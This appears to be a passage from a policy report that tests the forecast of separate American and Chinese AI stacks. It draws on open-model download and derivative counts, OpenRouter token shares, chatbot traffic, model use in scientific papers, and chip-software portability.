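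Android also suggests that lock-in might eventually come from closed services built on top of open software. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with small networks or weak reputations tend to favour compatibility, while those with large networks tend to resist it. Google gave Android away when it was a late entrant competing with Symbian and the iPhone. As Android grew, more of what users valued moved into the closed services on top of it, and Google's control came to depend on those services. Chinese AI companies that publish their weights are also challengers who need users. Rhodium Group reports that some have already moved to licences under which large commercial users must negotiate separate terms. Anyone who has downloaded today's weights can keep them, as Huawei kept the open part of Android, but Huawei was hurt by losing Google's services.

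## Download counts: which open models developers take

Developers usually get open-weight models from the Hub, a website run by the New York company Hugging Face that hosts nearly three million public models. Chinese laboratories publish there too, so a Qwen model normally reaches a developer in Seoul or São Paulo through an American distributor. The Hub's download records go back to 2020 and are the fullest evidence available on whose open models people choose. China has led the United States in these records since the summer of 2025, but the size of the lead depends heavily on how downloads are counted.

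### What counts as a download

A download is a request to Hugging Face for a model's files. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts every request, whether it comes from a person or an automated program. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records and counts at most one download per user, per model, per day.

Suppose a software company tests its product 40 times a day, and each test downloads the same small model. Over a year, the company adds 14,600 to the first count and 365 to the second. A bank that downloads a large model once, copies it to its own servers and uses it to answer a million customers adds one to each count.

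Some programs also keep fetching models that hardly anyone uses. For example, vLLM, a popular tool for running models, automatically loads OPT-125M, a small, old Meta model, during its tests. Longpre and colleagues therefore ignore downloads of models more than a year old.

Researchers must also decide whom to credit for a derivative model. Its uploader can name the parent model in a field called base_model. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes following these links until they end and crediting the developer of the last model. If a model has several parents, only the first one listed gets credit.

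If a lawyer in Brazil trains a Qwen model on local case law and a hobbyist in Germany compresses the result to run on a laptop, a download of the compressed version counts toward Germany by uploader and China by origin. If the lawyer left the field for the base model empty, counting by origin credits Brazil instead. Counting by origin would also make Saudi Arabia's ALLaM an American model.

Counting by origin is more useful for testing the two-stack forecast because it measures whose technology people start from. But it overstates dependence, since the Brazilian lawyer can keep using her model whatever Alibaba does next.

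### The ATOM Report

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, all of which take in text and produce text. They leave out image generators and the small models that software uses to search and classify documents, which are downloaded in huge numbers but have little to do with progress at the frontier. They assign each model to a region by its developer's headquarters. The rule is rough in places. For example, they list AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, under the United States and Hugging Face under Europe.

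In March 2025 American models had 177 million cumulative downloads, Chinese models had 97 million and European models had 65 million. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July. By March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Chinese models accounted for about 62 per cent of the 1.7 billion downloads in those twelve months, and American models for 32 per cent.

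The Chinese lead in downloads comes mostly from Alibaba's Qwen, which accounts for 942 million of the Chinese total, or more than four-fifths. The other Chinese laboratories together have roughly 210 million, less than half as many as Meta's Llama, which has 476 million. DeepSeek is better known than Qwen but had only 128 million in January 2026. It is strongest among models above 250 billion parameters, where it accounts for 47 per cent of downloads.

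Qwen's advantage comes from small models, which are cheap to run and easy to build into other software. Models below 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

Lambert and Brand removed abnormal daily spikes from their records up to July 2025 but added unfiltered counts for later months. The Chinese lead was 23 million downloads when the filtering stopped and 428 million by March 2026, so nearly all of it comes from the unfiltered period. The lead is probably real, because China had already caught up in the filtered data and other evidence points the same way, but its size is much less certain.

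### Large models and quick launches

Because small models dominate the totals, Lambert and Brand also built a measure that compares like with like, the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

RAM = a model's downloads *t* days after release ÷ the tenth-highest downloads among models of similar size at the same age

A score of 1 means that a model matches the tenth most popular model of its size. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B scored 17 after a week and 11 after two months. Two well-known Chinese models scored much lower after 90 days, with DeepSeek V3.2 at 0.59 and Zhipu's GLM 4.7 at 0.63.

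Lambert and Brand take this as a sign that American models are relatively popular. However, their own figures make the contrast between countries look weaker. GLM-5, also from Zhipu, scored 20 after a month. High scores are also harder to reach in some size classes than in others. After 90 days, GPT-OSS 120B had 10.3 million downloads and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had 10.4 million, yet GPT-OSS scored 21.7 and Kimi 9.6. Kimi is in a larger size class, where reaching tenth place takes more than twice as many downloads.

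DeepSeek V3.2 also recovered, going from fewer than 700,000 downloads after 90 days to 16 million by 23 May 2026, the fourth-highest total among the largest models. Developers may have started using it late, or a widely used program may have started downloading it automatically.

Still, developers quickly took up GPT-OSS, a good American model, while Chinese models led in total downloads. That would be hard to explain if developers were locked in to Chinese suppliers.

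### Who builds on whom

Making a derivative of a model takes more effort than downloading it, so derivatives are better evidence that someone has used the model. Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if it names a tracked model as its parent and has more than five downloads. They exclude copies that uploaders have only converted to run on personal computers.

By this count, the Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026, when Qwen alone had 69 per cent. But Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, and Qwen's usual share since May 2025 had been lower, at 40 per cent or more. A Stanford analysis, summarised in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, put the Chinese share at 63 per cent in September 2025.

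Two developers lost the lead in new derivatives in about two years. Models from France's Mistral were the base for 57 per cent of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and had fallen to 11 per cent by February 2026. Switching to another base model therefore appears to be easy, at least for new projects.

Estimates of the number of Qwen derivatives vary by a factor of nearly three. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 counting every model tagged Qwen. Its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google and about 58,000 for Meta. Alibaba's own figure is above 300,000, according to an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Zhang, 2026).

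Figures for a single country outside the US and China are rarer and more useful here. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), also in Global Times, reports a study by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea. The study covers the 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on the Hub between January and August 2026. Chinese models were the base for 49.3 per cent of them, American models for 35.9 per cent and South Korean models for 14.9 per cent. The Chinese share was 1.2 per cent in 2023 and 22 per cent in 2025.

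South Korean developers have moved toward Chinese models, though more than a third still start from American ones. If the world were splitting into two blocs, developers in such a close American ally should be moving toward American models instead. The study doesn't establish whether individual teams use both. A newspaper controlled by the Chinese state featured the findings, and it had an obvious reason to do so.

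Most models above 100 billion parameters that American developers released in 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's August report.

### Counts from August and September 2026

Hugging Face's August report covers activity on the Hub since January. In almost every month, the largest open model from a Chinese laboratory was bigger than any from an American one. However, the American chip makers AMD and Nvidia published the most new open models, with more than 200 each. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* suggests that they publish models partly to demonstrate their chips.

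theCUBE Research puts Qwen's downloads for the period at about two billion, while Zhang gives more than three billion, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Even the lower Qwen figure is almost five times Google's.

A still later count, *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), comes from The Stochastic Parrot, a site that AI systems run and write. The article uses Hugging Face's public 30-day counts and credits downloads of derivatives to the developer of the original model. Qwen's share of language-model downloads was 7 per cent in July 2024, 29 per cent in September 2025 and 51 per cent in September 2026. Meta's share had fallen to 4.6 per cent by then, mainly because total downloads nearly tripled in a year. Meta's own downloads fell by only a fifth over that year, from 50.7 million to 40.8 million a month.

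### Why the published shares differ

Chinese models had 17.1 per cent of downloads and American models 15.8 per cent, according to Longpre and colleagues. Other widely quoted figures for roughly the same time are far higher. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives 44.2 per cent for Chinese models and 27.9 per cent for American ones, using a public dashboard that accompanies the Longpre study. *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025) uses the same dashboard.

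Hugging Face's March 2026 report puts the Chinese share of downloads over the previous year at 41 per cent. It does not give the American share, but daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* puts it at 36.5 per cent. Journalists, including Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face CEO*, were still quoting the 41 per cent figure in August.

| China | US | Period | Models | Counting rule | Source |
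|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1% | 15.8% | Aug 2024 – Aug 2025 | All types, under a year old | One per user, model and day | Longpre and colleagues |
| 44.2% | 27.9% | 2025 | All types, under a year old | Public counts, with repeats | The Decoder |
| 41% | 36.5% | Feb 2025 – Feb 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | daily.dev |
| 56% | 35% | Nov 2023 – Mar 2026 | About 1,500 language models | Every request, spikes removed until July 2025 | Lambert and Brand |

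The shares in the last row are calculated from the totals given earlier. They are high partly because Lambert and Brand track only established developers in three regions. Longpre and colleagues include everyone, and in their main ranking individuals without an affiliation have 33.8 per cent of downloads and online communities have 23.8 per cent, which leaves much less for any country. Many of those individuals and communities repackage Chinese or American models, and downloads of the repackaged versions count as theirs in this ranking.

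China's share is 1.08 times the American share in the first row and 1.58 times in the second. Treating individuals and communities differently could raise both countries' shares, but it would not by itself widen the gap between them. Repeat downloads also matter. Praas and colleagues point out that the public figures include people who download a model many times, sometimes to push up its count. With repeats removed, large models such as DeepSeek-R1 rank higher.

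China leads in all four counts. Its lead is narrow when the count covers all types of models and excludes repeat downloads, and wide when it covers only language models and includes most repeats.

### What download counts leave out

The published counts do not include the downloader's location, which is their most serious gap for the two-stack forecast. Nathan Lambert, who runs the newsletter Interconnects, once told a reader that Hugging Face did not offer downloads by region. Hugging Face did observe in its March report that people typically use models most in the region where they were developed. If so, part of the download total for Chinese models comes from China itself, and their share in third countries could be lower than their global share. The counts also omit ModelScope, another site that many Chinese developers use.

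Download counts are also a poor measure of how much a model is used. Cloud companies keep their own copies and serve them to thousands of customers. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* mentions that the start-up behind the coding tool Cursor adapted its Composer model from a large Chinese one. Cursor's users don't download anything from the Hub to use it. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Xiaomi's MiMo reached more than a quarter of open-model traffic within weeks without a matching rise in downloads.

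Download counts leave out closed models. Longpre and colleagues cite research estimating that closed models account for 80 per cent of AI usage and 95 per cent of revenue. The counts exclude someone in Jakarta who pays for ChatGPT every month, but include every download by a test server that fetches Qwen each night. A country could therefore lead in downloads and still supply only a small part of the AI that people use.

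Automated downloads inflate the totals most for small, old models. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns sentences into numbers so that software can compare them. It had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, nearly as many as the lower estimate for the whole Qwen family. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* gives its share as 9.1 per cent of downloads among the 3,000 most popular models in a snapshot from 9 July.

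Among models that state their size, those below one billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads in the Hub's history, and those above 100 billion for about 1 per cent. None of the 25 most-downloaded models of 2026 came out that year, and 13 date from 2022. Coding agents now also download models directly, so a growing number of downloads may not reflect a human choice. Lambert and Brand nevertheless find that their other measures, including derivatives and traffic on OpenRouter, follow the same trend.

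### How long the Chinese supply might last

The Chinese laboratories Baidu and Moonshot both moved from mostly closed to open releases in the first half of 2025, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"*. Baidu published nothing on the Hub in 2024 and more than 100 models and other releases in 2025. Companies that changed this quickly could return to closed releases.

The main commercial reason to do so is that free weights earn nothing by themselves. Companies use them to attract customers for paid access to hosted models, cloud services, chips or other products. Alibaba's large cloud business can benefit, but laboratories without one face a difficult home market. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes Chinese customers as less willing to pay for software and reports that Beijing subsidises access to models to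 make up for it.

Investors have so far covered the shortfall. MiniMax raised $619 million by listing in Hong Kong. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion at a $74 billion valuation in August 2026. The money gives both companies time to keep publishing, but shareholders will eventually want returns, and holding back the best models is one way to earn them.

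A milder step is to publish the weights under a stricter licence. theCUBE Research reports that some providers have introduced revenue thresholds or custom conditions, which fits Rhodium Group's finding that some Chinese companies now require large commercial users to negotiate. A student or small firm might never notice such terms, but a bank or telecom company in a third country would have to negotiate with the Chinese developer or go through a cloud company that had already done so. Qwen's developers still publish most of its models under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. Versions already downloaded under it stay usable on the same terms.

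Hugging Face finds that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Meta's decline suggests that if Alibaba stopped publishing strong new models, existing users would keep the old Qwen models for a while, but new projects would start from something else.

Beijing could also restrict the release of open models. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) find in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief, that government support played a substantial role in the growth of Chinese open-weight models, and they warn that it may not continue. The most likely reason for a change of policy is concern about dangerous capabilities. If the government worried that a model could attack computer networks, it would have to act before release, because nobody can recall published weights. Restrictions would probably apply first to the largest models. Most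 downloads are of small models, so the Chinese share of downloads could stay high for some time after the best Chinese models became closed.

American companies and institutes are the most obvious alternative suppliers. AI World lists Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron and Olmo, from the non-profit institute Ai2, but leaves open whether any of them can match Qwen's adoption. Models from Nvidia, Ai2 and IBM together were downloaded only about 54 million times between August 2025 and late March 2026. Newer models may do better. By Lambert and Brand's figures, Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B had 5.2 million downloads two months after release, about eleven times as many as the tenth most downloaded model of its size had at that age.

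If American open models caught up, developers in third countries could switch to them about as easily as they switched from Llama to Qwen. China's share of downloads would fall, but users could still run open models on whatever chips and cloud services they had. They would lose much of that freedom only if labs in both countries stopped publishing the weights of competitive models.

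## Usage records: which models people run, and where

Usage records measure the behaviour that the two-stack forecast describes more directly than download counts do, but each record covers only part of the market. In November 2026 Chinese models had more than half of the traffic on the routing service OpenRouter. In August 2025 Chinese chatbots had about 6 per cent of the world's visits to AI chatbot websites. Much changed in the fifteen months between the two figures. They also describe different people, since OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers and the website visits come mostly from ordinary users.

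### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives developers one account for models from many suppliers. A developer sends a request that names a model, OpenRouter forwards it to a company that runs that model, and the developer pays by the token. Trying a different model usually means changing the name in the request. OpenRouter publishes weekly rankings of models by tokens, and journalists quote these rankings more than any other measure of what developers run.

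Lambert and Brand used OpenRouter's monthly figures for the ten most-used open models. Within that group, Chinese models' share rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4 per cent to zero in a year, though zero means only that no Llama model remained in the top ten.

Closed models carried most of the traffic for much of that period. OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz studied 100 trillion tokens and found that closed models had a 70 per cent share, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. Chinese open models rose from 1.2 per cent of all traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent during 2025. By April 2026, Chinese models had 52 per cent of tokens in the weekly top nine, up from 15 per cent a year earlier, according to CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026).

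Chinese models led American ones in call volume on OpenRouter for the thirtieth week in a row in the week ending 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens that week, about 29 times as many as a year before. Of the top nine models, six were Chinese, with a total of 111 trillion tokens, and three were American, with 19 trillion.

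News reports often leave out the other 80 trillion tokens, which went to models outside the top nine. The reports therefore show that China led, but not the exact split. China's top models alone had 53 per cent of all traffic, and its full share could have been much higher. The American share could have been anywhere between 9 and 47 per cent.

Weekly changes are less reliable still. From 5 to 11 October the Chinese total rose by 51 per cent, according to the Global Times article *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026). That is about 29 trillion tokens, while the whole platform grew by only 6 trillion. Some developers may have switched from other models. But if the national totals cover only the top nine models, a model that enters the ranking also adds its entire week's traffic to its country's total.

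Free models also distort the counts. Suppliers often give a new model away for a few weeks to attract users, and a developer may let a coding agent reread a whole project 50 times if it costs nothing. OpenRouter's ranking counts free and paid tokens alike. In the October week, two of the top five models were previews from the Chinese companies StepFun and Tencent, with 17 trillion tokens between them. Chu does not mention whether they were free. Even without them, Chinese models would still have had more than three and a half times as many tokens as American ones.

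A bigger problem is that, according to Yicai Global, OpenRouter's figures exclude the AI companies' own paid services, cloud platforms, models that firms run on their own machines, and consumer apps and websites. The figures therefore leave out a bank that buys Claude through Amazon and a student who uses ChatGPT in a browser. OpenRouter is also only one kind of intermediary. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* distinguishes wholesale marketplaces such as OpenRouter from public gateways such as Vercel and from gateways that companies run behind their own firewalls. These internal gateways probably carry more of the sensitive work, and their traffic is private.

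These gaps probably make Chinese models look stronger than they are in the whole market. American companies sell closed models directly and through the big clouds, so a customer who has settled on one of those models has little need for a router. Routers are more useful to developers who are still comparing prices.

### Tokens and spending

A token from an expensive model and a token from a cheap one count the same in OpenRouter's ranking. CodeSOTA notes that tokens from premium suppliers cost 10 to 30 times more than others. If *C* is the number of Chinese tokens, *A* the number of American tokens, and an American token costs *k* times as much as a Chinese one, then

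Chinese share of spending = C ÷ (C + k × A)

With the figures for the top nine models in the November week, C is 111 and A is 19. The results for several price gaps are:

| Price of an American token, relative to a Chinese one | Chinese share of spending |
|---|---|
| The same | 85% |
| 6.6 times (the leading models in May 2026) | 47% |
| 10 times | 37% |
| 30 times | 16% |

American and Chinese models would bring in equal revenue if American tokens cost about 5.8 times as much as Chinese ones. This is only an illustration, because both countries sell cheap and expensive models. But the Chinese models at the top of the ranking are mostly small, fast versions that cost less than their makers' best ones, so the real price gap is more likely to be large than small. China could therefore lead easily in tokens while American companies earned most of the money.

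Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's own revenue per token fell by about 60 per cent in the months after March 2026, as Chinese open models grew to more than half of its traffic. Yicai Global also finds that foreign models remain highly competitive when customers pay for high-value tasks, and that Chinese companies struggle to make money from their traffic.

It is less clear how far price drives the choice of model. Tunguz (2025), an investor who writes about software, observed in December that demand on OpenRouter responded only weakly to price. Even very large price differences did not move all users, and closed suppliers kept their pricing power for the most important work. The enormous growth of Chinese traffic in 2026 does not necessarily contradict this, because American traffic did not collapse. The top American models had 21.8 trillion tokens in a week of September, according to Yicai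 Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and 19.2 trillion in the November week, while the platform as a whole grew by two-thirds. Developers may have kept paying American companies for difficult tasks while giving cheap Chinese models a lot of new work that was previously too expensive.

Model routing produces this pattern inside a single firm. An insurer might use a Chinese model to sort 900 million tokens of claims and an American model, at ten times the price per token, to handle 100 million tokens of disputed cases. The Chinese model would process 90 per cent of the insurer's tokens, while the American model would account for 53 per cent of its spending. Either share alone would suggest that the insurer had chosen one country's models, when it depends on both.

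Token counts are a better measure than spending of which models do the routine work. Spending matters more for which laboratories can afford to train the next generation of models, and it is a better indicator of how much a customer would lose without the supplier.

### Visits to chatbots in 135 countries

Most people use AI through a chatbot, usually a free one, and never use a router. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, is the broadest comparison of countries. The study uses the web analytics company Similarweb's estimates of monthly visits to seven American and 13 Chinese AI services in 135 countries from April 2024 to August 2025.

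Chinese services had about 3 per cent of visits before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Two months later they had 13 per cent, and their monthly visits had grown from 136 million to 763 million. By August 2025 their share had fallen to roughly 6 per cent. American services kept growing, so DeepSeek's early users seem mostly to have added to the market. Some presumably tried DeepSeek while continuing to use ChatGPT, but Similarweb's figures are counts of visits and don't show which sites each person used.

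App downloads show a similar gap between trying DeepSeek and using it regularly. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) reports that DeepSeek was the most downloaded app in 140 markets, including Brazil and India, in the weeks after the launch. Wang and Siler-Evans cite an estimate that by June 2025 people had installed it about a tenth as often as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini combined.

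The Chinese share rose in every country in the study, most in Russia and in parts of the Middle East, Africa and South America, and least in Europe, Australia, and East and South Asia. In Yemen it went from 5.1 per cent to 35.3 per cent, and in the United States from 0.4 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Chinese services had more than 10 per cent of visits in 30 countries, including 11 where they had more than 20 per cent. In the other 105 countries, at least nine visits in ten went to American services. Those country figures are averages for January to August 2025, which includes the DeepSeek boom, so many of the shares had probably fallen by the end of the period.

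Chinese services did better in poorer countries, even after the study controlled for earlier use and political freedom. But the correlation with income per person was only −0.25, so income alone accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation between countries.

Wang and Siler-Evans tested three other explanations and found none convincing. Chinese models cost developers one-sixth to one-quarter as much as American ones, but about 98 per cent of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. Chinese models had largely caught up in the number of languages they supported. China's embassies made 401 announcements of AI cooperation and American embassies made 304, but embassy workshops seem unlikely to affect which chatbot people use. The study suggests that Chinese models were not good enough to attract many users before R1, and leaves open what has guided people's choices since.

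Web visits don't capture use through phone apps, developers' programs or models that people run on their own computers. Leaving out models run on people's own computers probably understates China's share, because users can download many Chinese models but not the leading American ones. The data also stop in August 2025. Many Chinese models have come out since then, and the share of visits could easily have changed, perhaps as fast as it did in early 2025.

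### Where American services are missing

Microsoft estimates AI use from data sent back by computers running its software. *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company adjusts these data for access to devices and for use on phones to estimate the share of working-age people who use AI in each of 147 economies. Microsoft's latest estimate is 18.8 per cent of the world's working-age population in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's September report.

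The most useful country figures for DeepSeek are older, from the second half of 2025. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put DeepSeek's market share at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. It was also popular in Iran. Usage in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions, while usage in North America, Europe, Israel and South Korea was low. Microsoft's next report, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), focuses on how many people use AI rather than which companies' models they use.

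These shares are rough. Microsoft's data lean toward desktop computers and the company's own customers, according to Constellation Research's *DeepSeek's launch set off China's AI boom*. An 89 per cent share for DeepSeek in China would leave at most 11 per cent for ByteDance's popular chatbot Doubao and all the other Chinese services that Wang and Siler-Evans tracked. Microsoft's data therefore probably miss much of the Chinese market, particularly on phones. Microsoft also competes with DeepSeek and has banned its employees from using it.

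The ranking of countries is more believable than the exact numbers, because Microsoft and Similarweb broadly agree on it. The top countries are those where American services are restricted or hard to reach. OpenAI withdrew its service from China in July 2024, and sanctions complicate or prevent American sales to Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran. A student in Minsk who uses DeepSeek may have picked the best product she could get. Her choice fits part of the forecast, since her access depends on where the supplier is based, but it does not show that Beijing has drawn Belarus into a Chinese stack.

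Belarus and Cuba also have few AI users, so their large Chinese shares represent little use. Africa matters more for the future. According to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026), DeepSeek was often common where it was the default chatbot on widely sold phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei. Microsoft says Huawei and other partners also promoted DeepSeek in African markets and connected it to telecom services.

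This is the best sign of bundling in the usage records. A person who buys a phone gets a chatbot with it, and people often keep defaults. The bundling is weak, though, because the phone's owner can usually install ChatGPT or open it in a browser. Most Africans who use AI seem to use American services. In Similarweb's data, Chinese services received more than a fifth of visits in only 11 countries, some of them outside Africa. The region is better described as using both American and Chinese services, with an American majority, than as leaning toward China.

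According to Microsoft, 28.8 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used AI in the second quarter of 2026, against 16.2 per cent in the Global South. Given the world average of 18.8 per cent, about two-thirds of users must already live in the South, a share so large that Microsoft's definition of the South must include China. If use in the rest of the South catches up, suppliers that do well there will gain more from the growth than suppliers whose customers are in Europe.

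South Korea shows almost the opposite pattern from Belarus. By Microsoft's account, DeepSeek has hardly any users there, and the country has more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any other except the United States. Yet nearly half of the models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face in 2026 were built on Chinese ones. Counting only chatbot users would therefore put the country in an American bloc, even though its developers use both American and Chinese models.

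### Models in scientific papers

Researchers usually name the models they use, so scientific papers are one of the few public records that show several models used in the same project. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of AI models. Many names are ambiguous. Solar, for example, is a language model, but in most papers the word refers to the sun. Dunivin trained one classifier to check that a name referred to a model, another to separate models the authors used from models they only mentioned, and a third to remove statements that the authors had used AI to help write the paper.

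The University of Stuttgart study's method left 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. In tests, the classifier that detects use matched labels from DeepSeek's V4 Flash about 89 per cent of the time. Dunivin had first checked V4 Flash against 150 passages labelled by hand. OpenAI's Codex helped compile the list of model names.

Dunivin separates papers that use one family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, from those that use several. The single-family papers are the better guide to which models researchers choose when they must pick one. GPT's share of these papers fell from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent in the first half of 2026, while Qwen's reached 22.0 per cent. Meta's Llama had 8.6 per cent, Gemini 6.2, Claude 4.0 and DeepSeek 3.0. Open-weight models had 44 per cent. Chinese models made up 60.5 per cent of that open-weight use, or about 27 per cent of all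 single-family papers.

Much of the Chinese growth comes from China. Dunivin estimated the probability that a paper with one family relied on a Chinese open-weight model, adjusting for research field and publication date:

| Authors of the paper | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First or last author at a Chinese institution | 2.2% | 37.1% |
| First or last author with a Chinese name, no Chinese institution | 0.6% | 15.4% |
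| Neither | 0.3% | 9.2% |

The last row is the most relevant one for third countries, although it also includes American researchers. Chinese open models went from almost nothing to about one paper in eleven, but other open-weight models had 18.5 per cent and closed models had 72 per cent. Even at Chinese institutions, closed models had about 48 per cent. GPT accounts for most closed-model use in the full sample, so Chinese researchers probably still rely heavily on an American model that its developer does not offer in China.

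The gap between rows is real, but its size is uncertain. Dunivin could identify a country for 77 per cent of all the papers that used one model family, but for only 39.5 per cent of those that used Qwen in 2026. The comparison would understate China's share of Qwen use if the papers without an identified country came mostly from China, and would understate Qwen's spread to other countries if they came mostly from elsewhere. The study also has no separate figures for countries such as India or Brazil, and it underrepresents newer models because papers appear months after the research.

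Papers that use several model families are more useful for testing whether people use only American or only Chinese models. They made up 64 per cent of the 2026 sample, up from 45 per cent in 2023, and used about three and a half families each on average. GPT appears in 64.6 per cent of them and Qwen in 62.1 per cent. These shares add up to 126.7 per cent, so at least 26.7 per cent of the papers used both. That is at least 7,700 papers in six months, or one in six of the whole 2026 sample, not counting other American and Chinese combinations such as Claude with Qwen or Gemini with DeepSeek.

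Many of these papers compare models, and a researcher who tests Qwen against GPT does not necessarily depend on either. But the work requires access to both models and the skill to run them, which researchers would lose in a world of two closed stacks.

### Why a high Chinese share is not a Chinese bloc

American companies sent about 58 per cent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in July 2026, according to *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a chart from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). DeepSeek had become the most popular choice. In early 2025 the Chinese share was below 10 per cent, and American models had about 80 per cent. Using Chinese models does not make these companies members of a Chinese bloc. They operate under American law, and many of them presumably also buy American models through channels that OpenRouter does not record.

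A 58 per cent share would no more place a company in Jakarta in a Chinese bloc than it would a company in Ohio. A bloc would require users who rely on one side and would find it expensive to leave. Shares of tokens or visits are averages over many users, so they cannot show whether either condition holds.

Changes over time are more informative, and they suggest that users can switch models easily. DeepSeek's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter fell from nearly 80 per cent in early 2025 to about 40 per cent by the end of that year, as Qwen and other Chinese models gained share, according to Tunguz. American companies moved most of their tokens on the platform from American to Chinese models in about a year and a half, and nothing in the way a router works would make it harder to switch back. Consumers were just as quick to visit DeepSeek's website in early 2025, but its share had halved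 by the summer.

This evidence has a selection problem. People choose a router because they want to switch models easily, and chatbot visitors lose even less by switching. The ease of switching in these data may therefore not extend to harder cases, such as agents with access to a firm's accounts or models that needed a regulator's approval.

Usage records also provide almost no evidence about bundling. A token count does not show which chip produced the tokens, and a company in Virginia can serve an open-weight Chinese model as easily as one in Hangzhou can. The exception is at the application layer, where some phones come with DeepSeek installed.

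## Chips and cloud: market data and export rules

The two-stack forecast is strongest at the bottom of the stack, because few companies can make advanced AI chips and governments can control their export. If third countries have to choose a side at any layer, it is probably this one.

### Moving code from Nvidia to Huawei

Running a model is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Programmers do this on Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia introduced in 2007. CUDA combines a programming language with libraries of routines that Nvidia has tuned for each generation of its chips. Huawei's counterpart for its Ascend chips is CANN.

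A kernel is a routine that runs on the chip and specifies how to divide a multiplication among the chip's many small processors and when to move numbers in and out of memory. Ascend chips have different processors and memory from Nvidia's, so a programmer has to rewrite a CUDA kernel for CANN, check that it gives the same results and tune it for speed. A job that uses many chips also needs new code for passing numbers between them.

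But most developers never write a kernel. They work in PyTorch, a free framework that Meta created. A developer writes one line of code for a multiplication, and PyTorch calls a suitable routine for the chip. Huawei maintains an adapter that connects PyTorch to CANN, and the model-running tool vLLM also has an Ascend version. Both are gateway technologies. A hospital that runs a standard Qwen model through vLLM has no CUDA code of its own, so moving to Ascend mainly involves installation and testing. But a laboratory that has written its own kernels for a new type of model has to redo much of that kernel work.

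Porting is also mostly a fixed cost. If it takes two engineers a month and costs $30,000, a firm with eight chips pays $3,750 per chip, and a firm with 8,000 chips pays $3.75. Large Chinese companies can therefore absorb the cost much more easily than a small buyer in Thailand. Once one of these companies publishes a working port of a popular model, the small buyer can use it for free.

Huawei is also changing its hardware. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US congressional committee, describes the new Ascend 950PR as notably more compatible with CUDA. Huawei wants to make it easier for Chinese developers to leave Nvidia, but this compatibility also makes it easier to write software for both companies' chips. If the design works as intended, the technical gap between the two stacks will narrow.

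### Who leads at each layer

Rhodium Group's August 2026 index, the broadest comparison of suppliers, converts market shares at eight layers into scores from 0 to 4. The G7+ in the table is the G7, the rest of the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

| Layer | United States | Other G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
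| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
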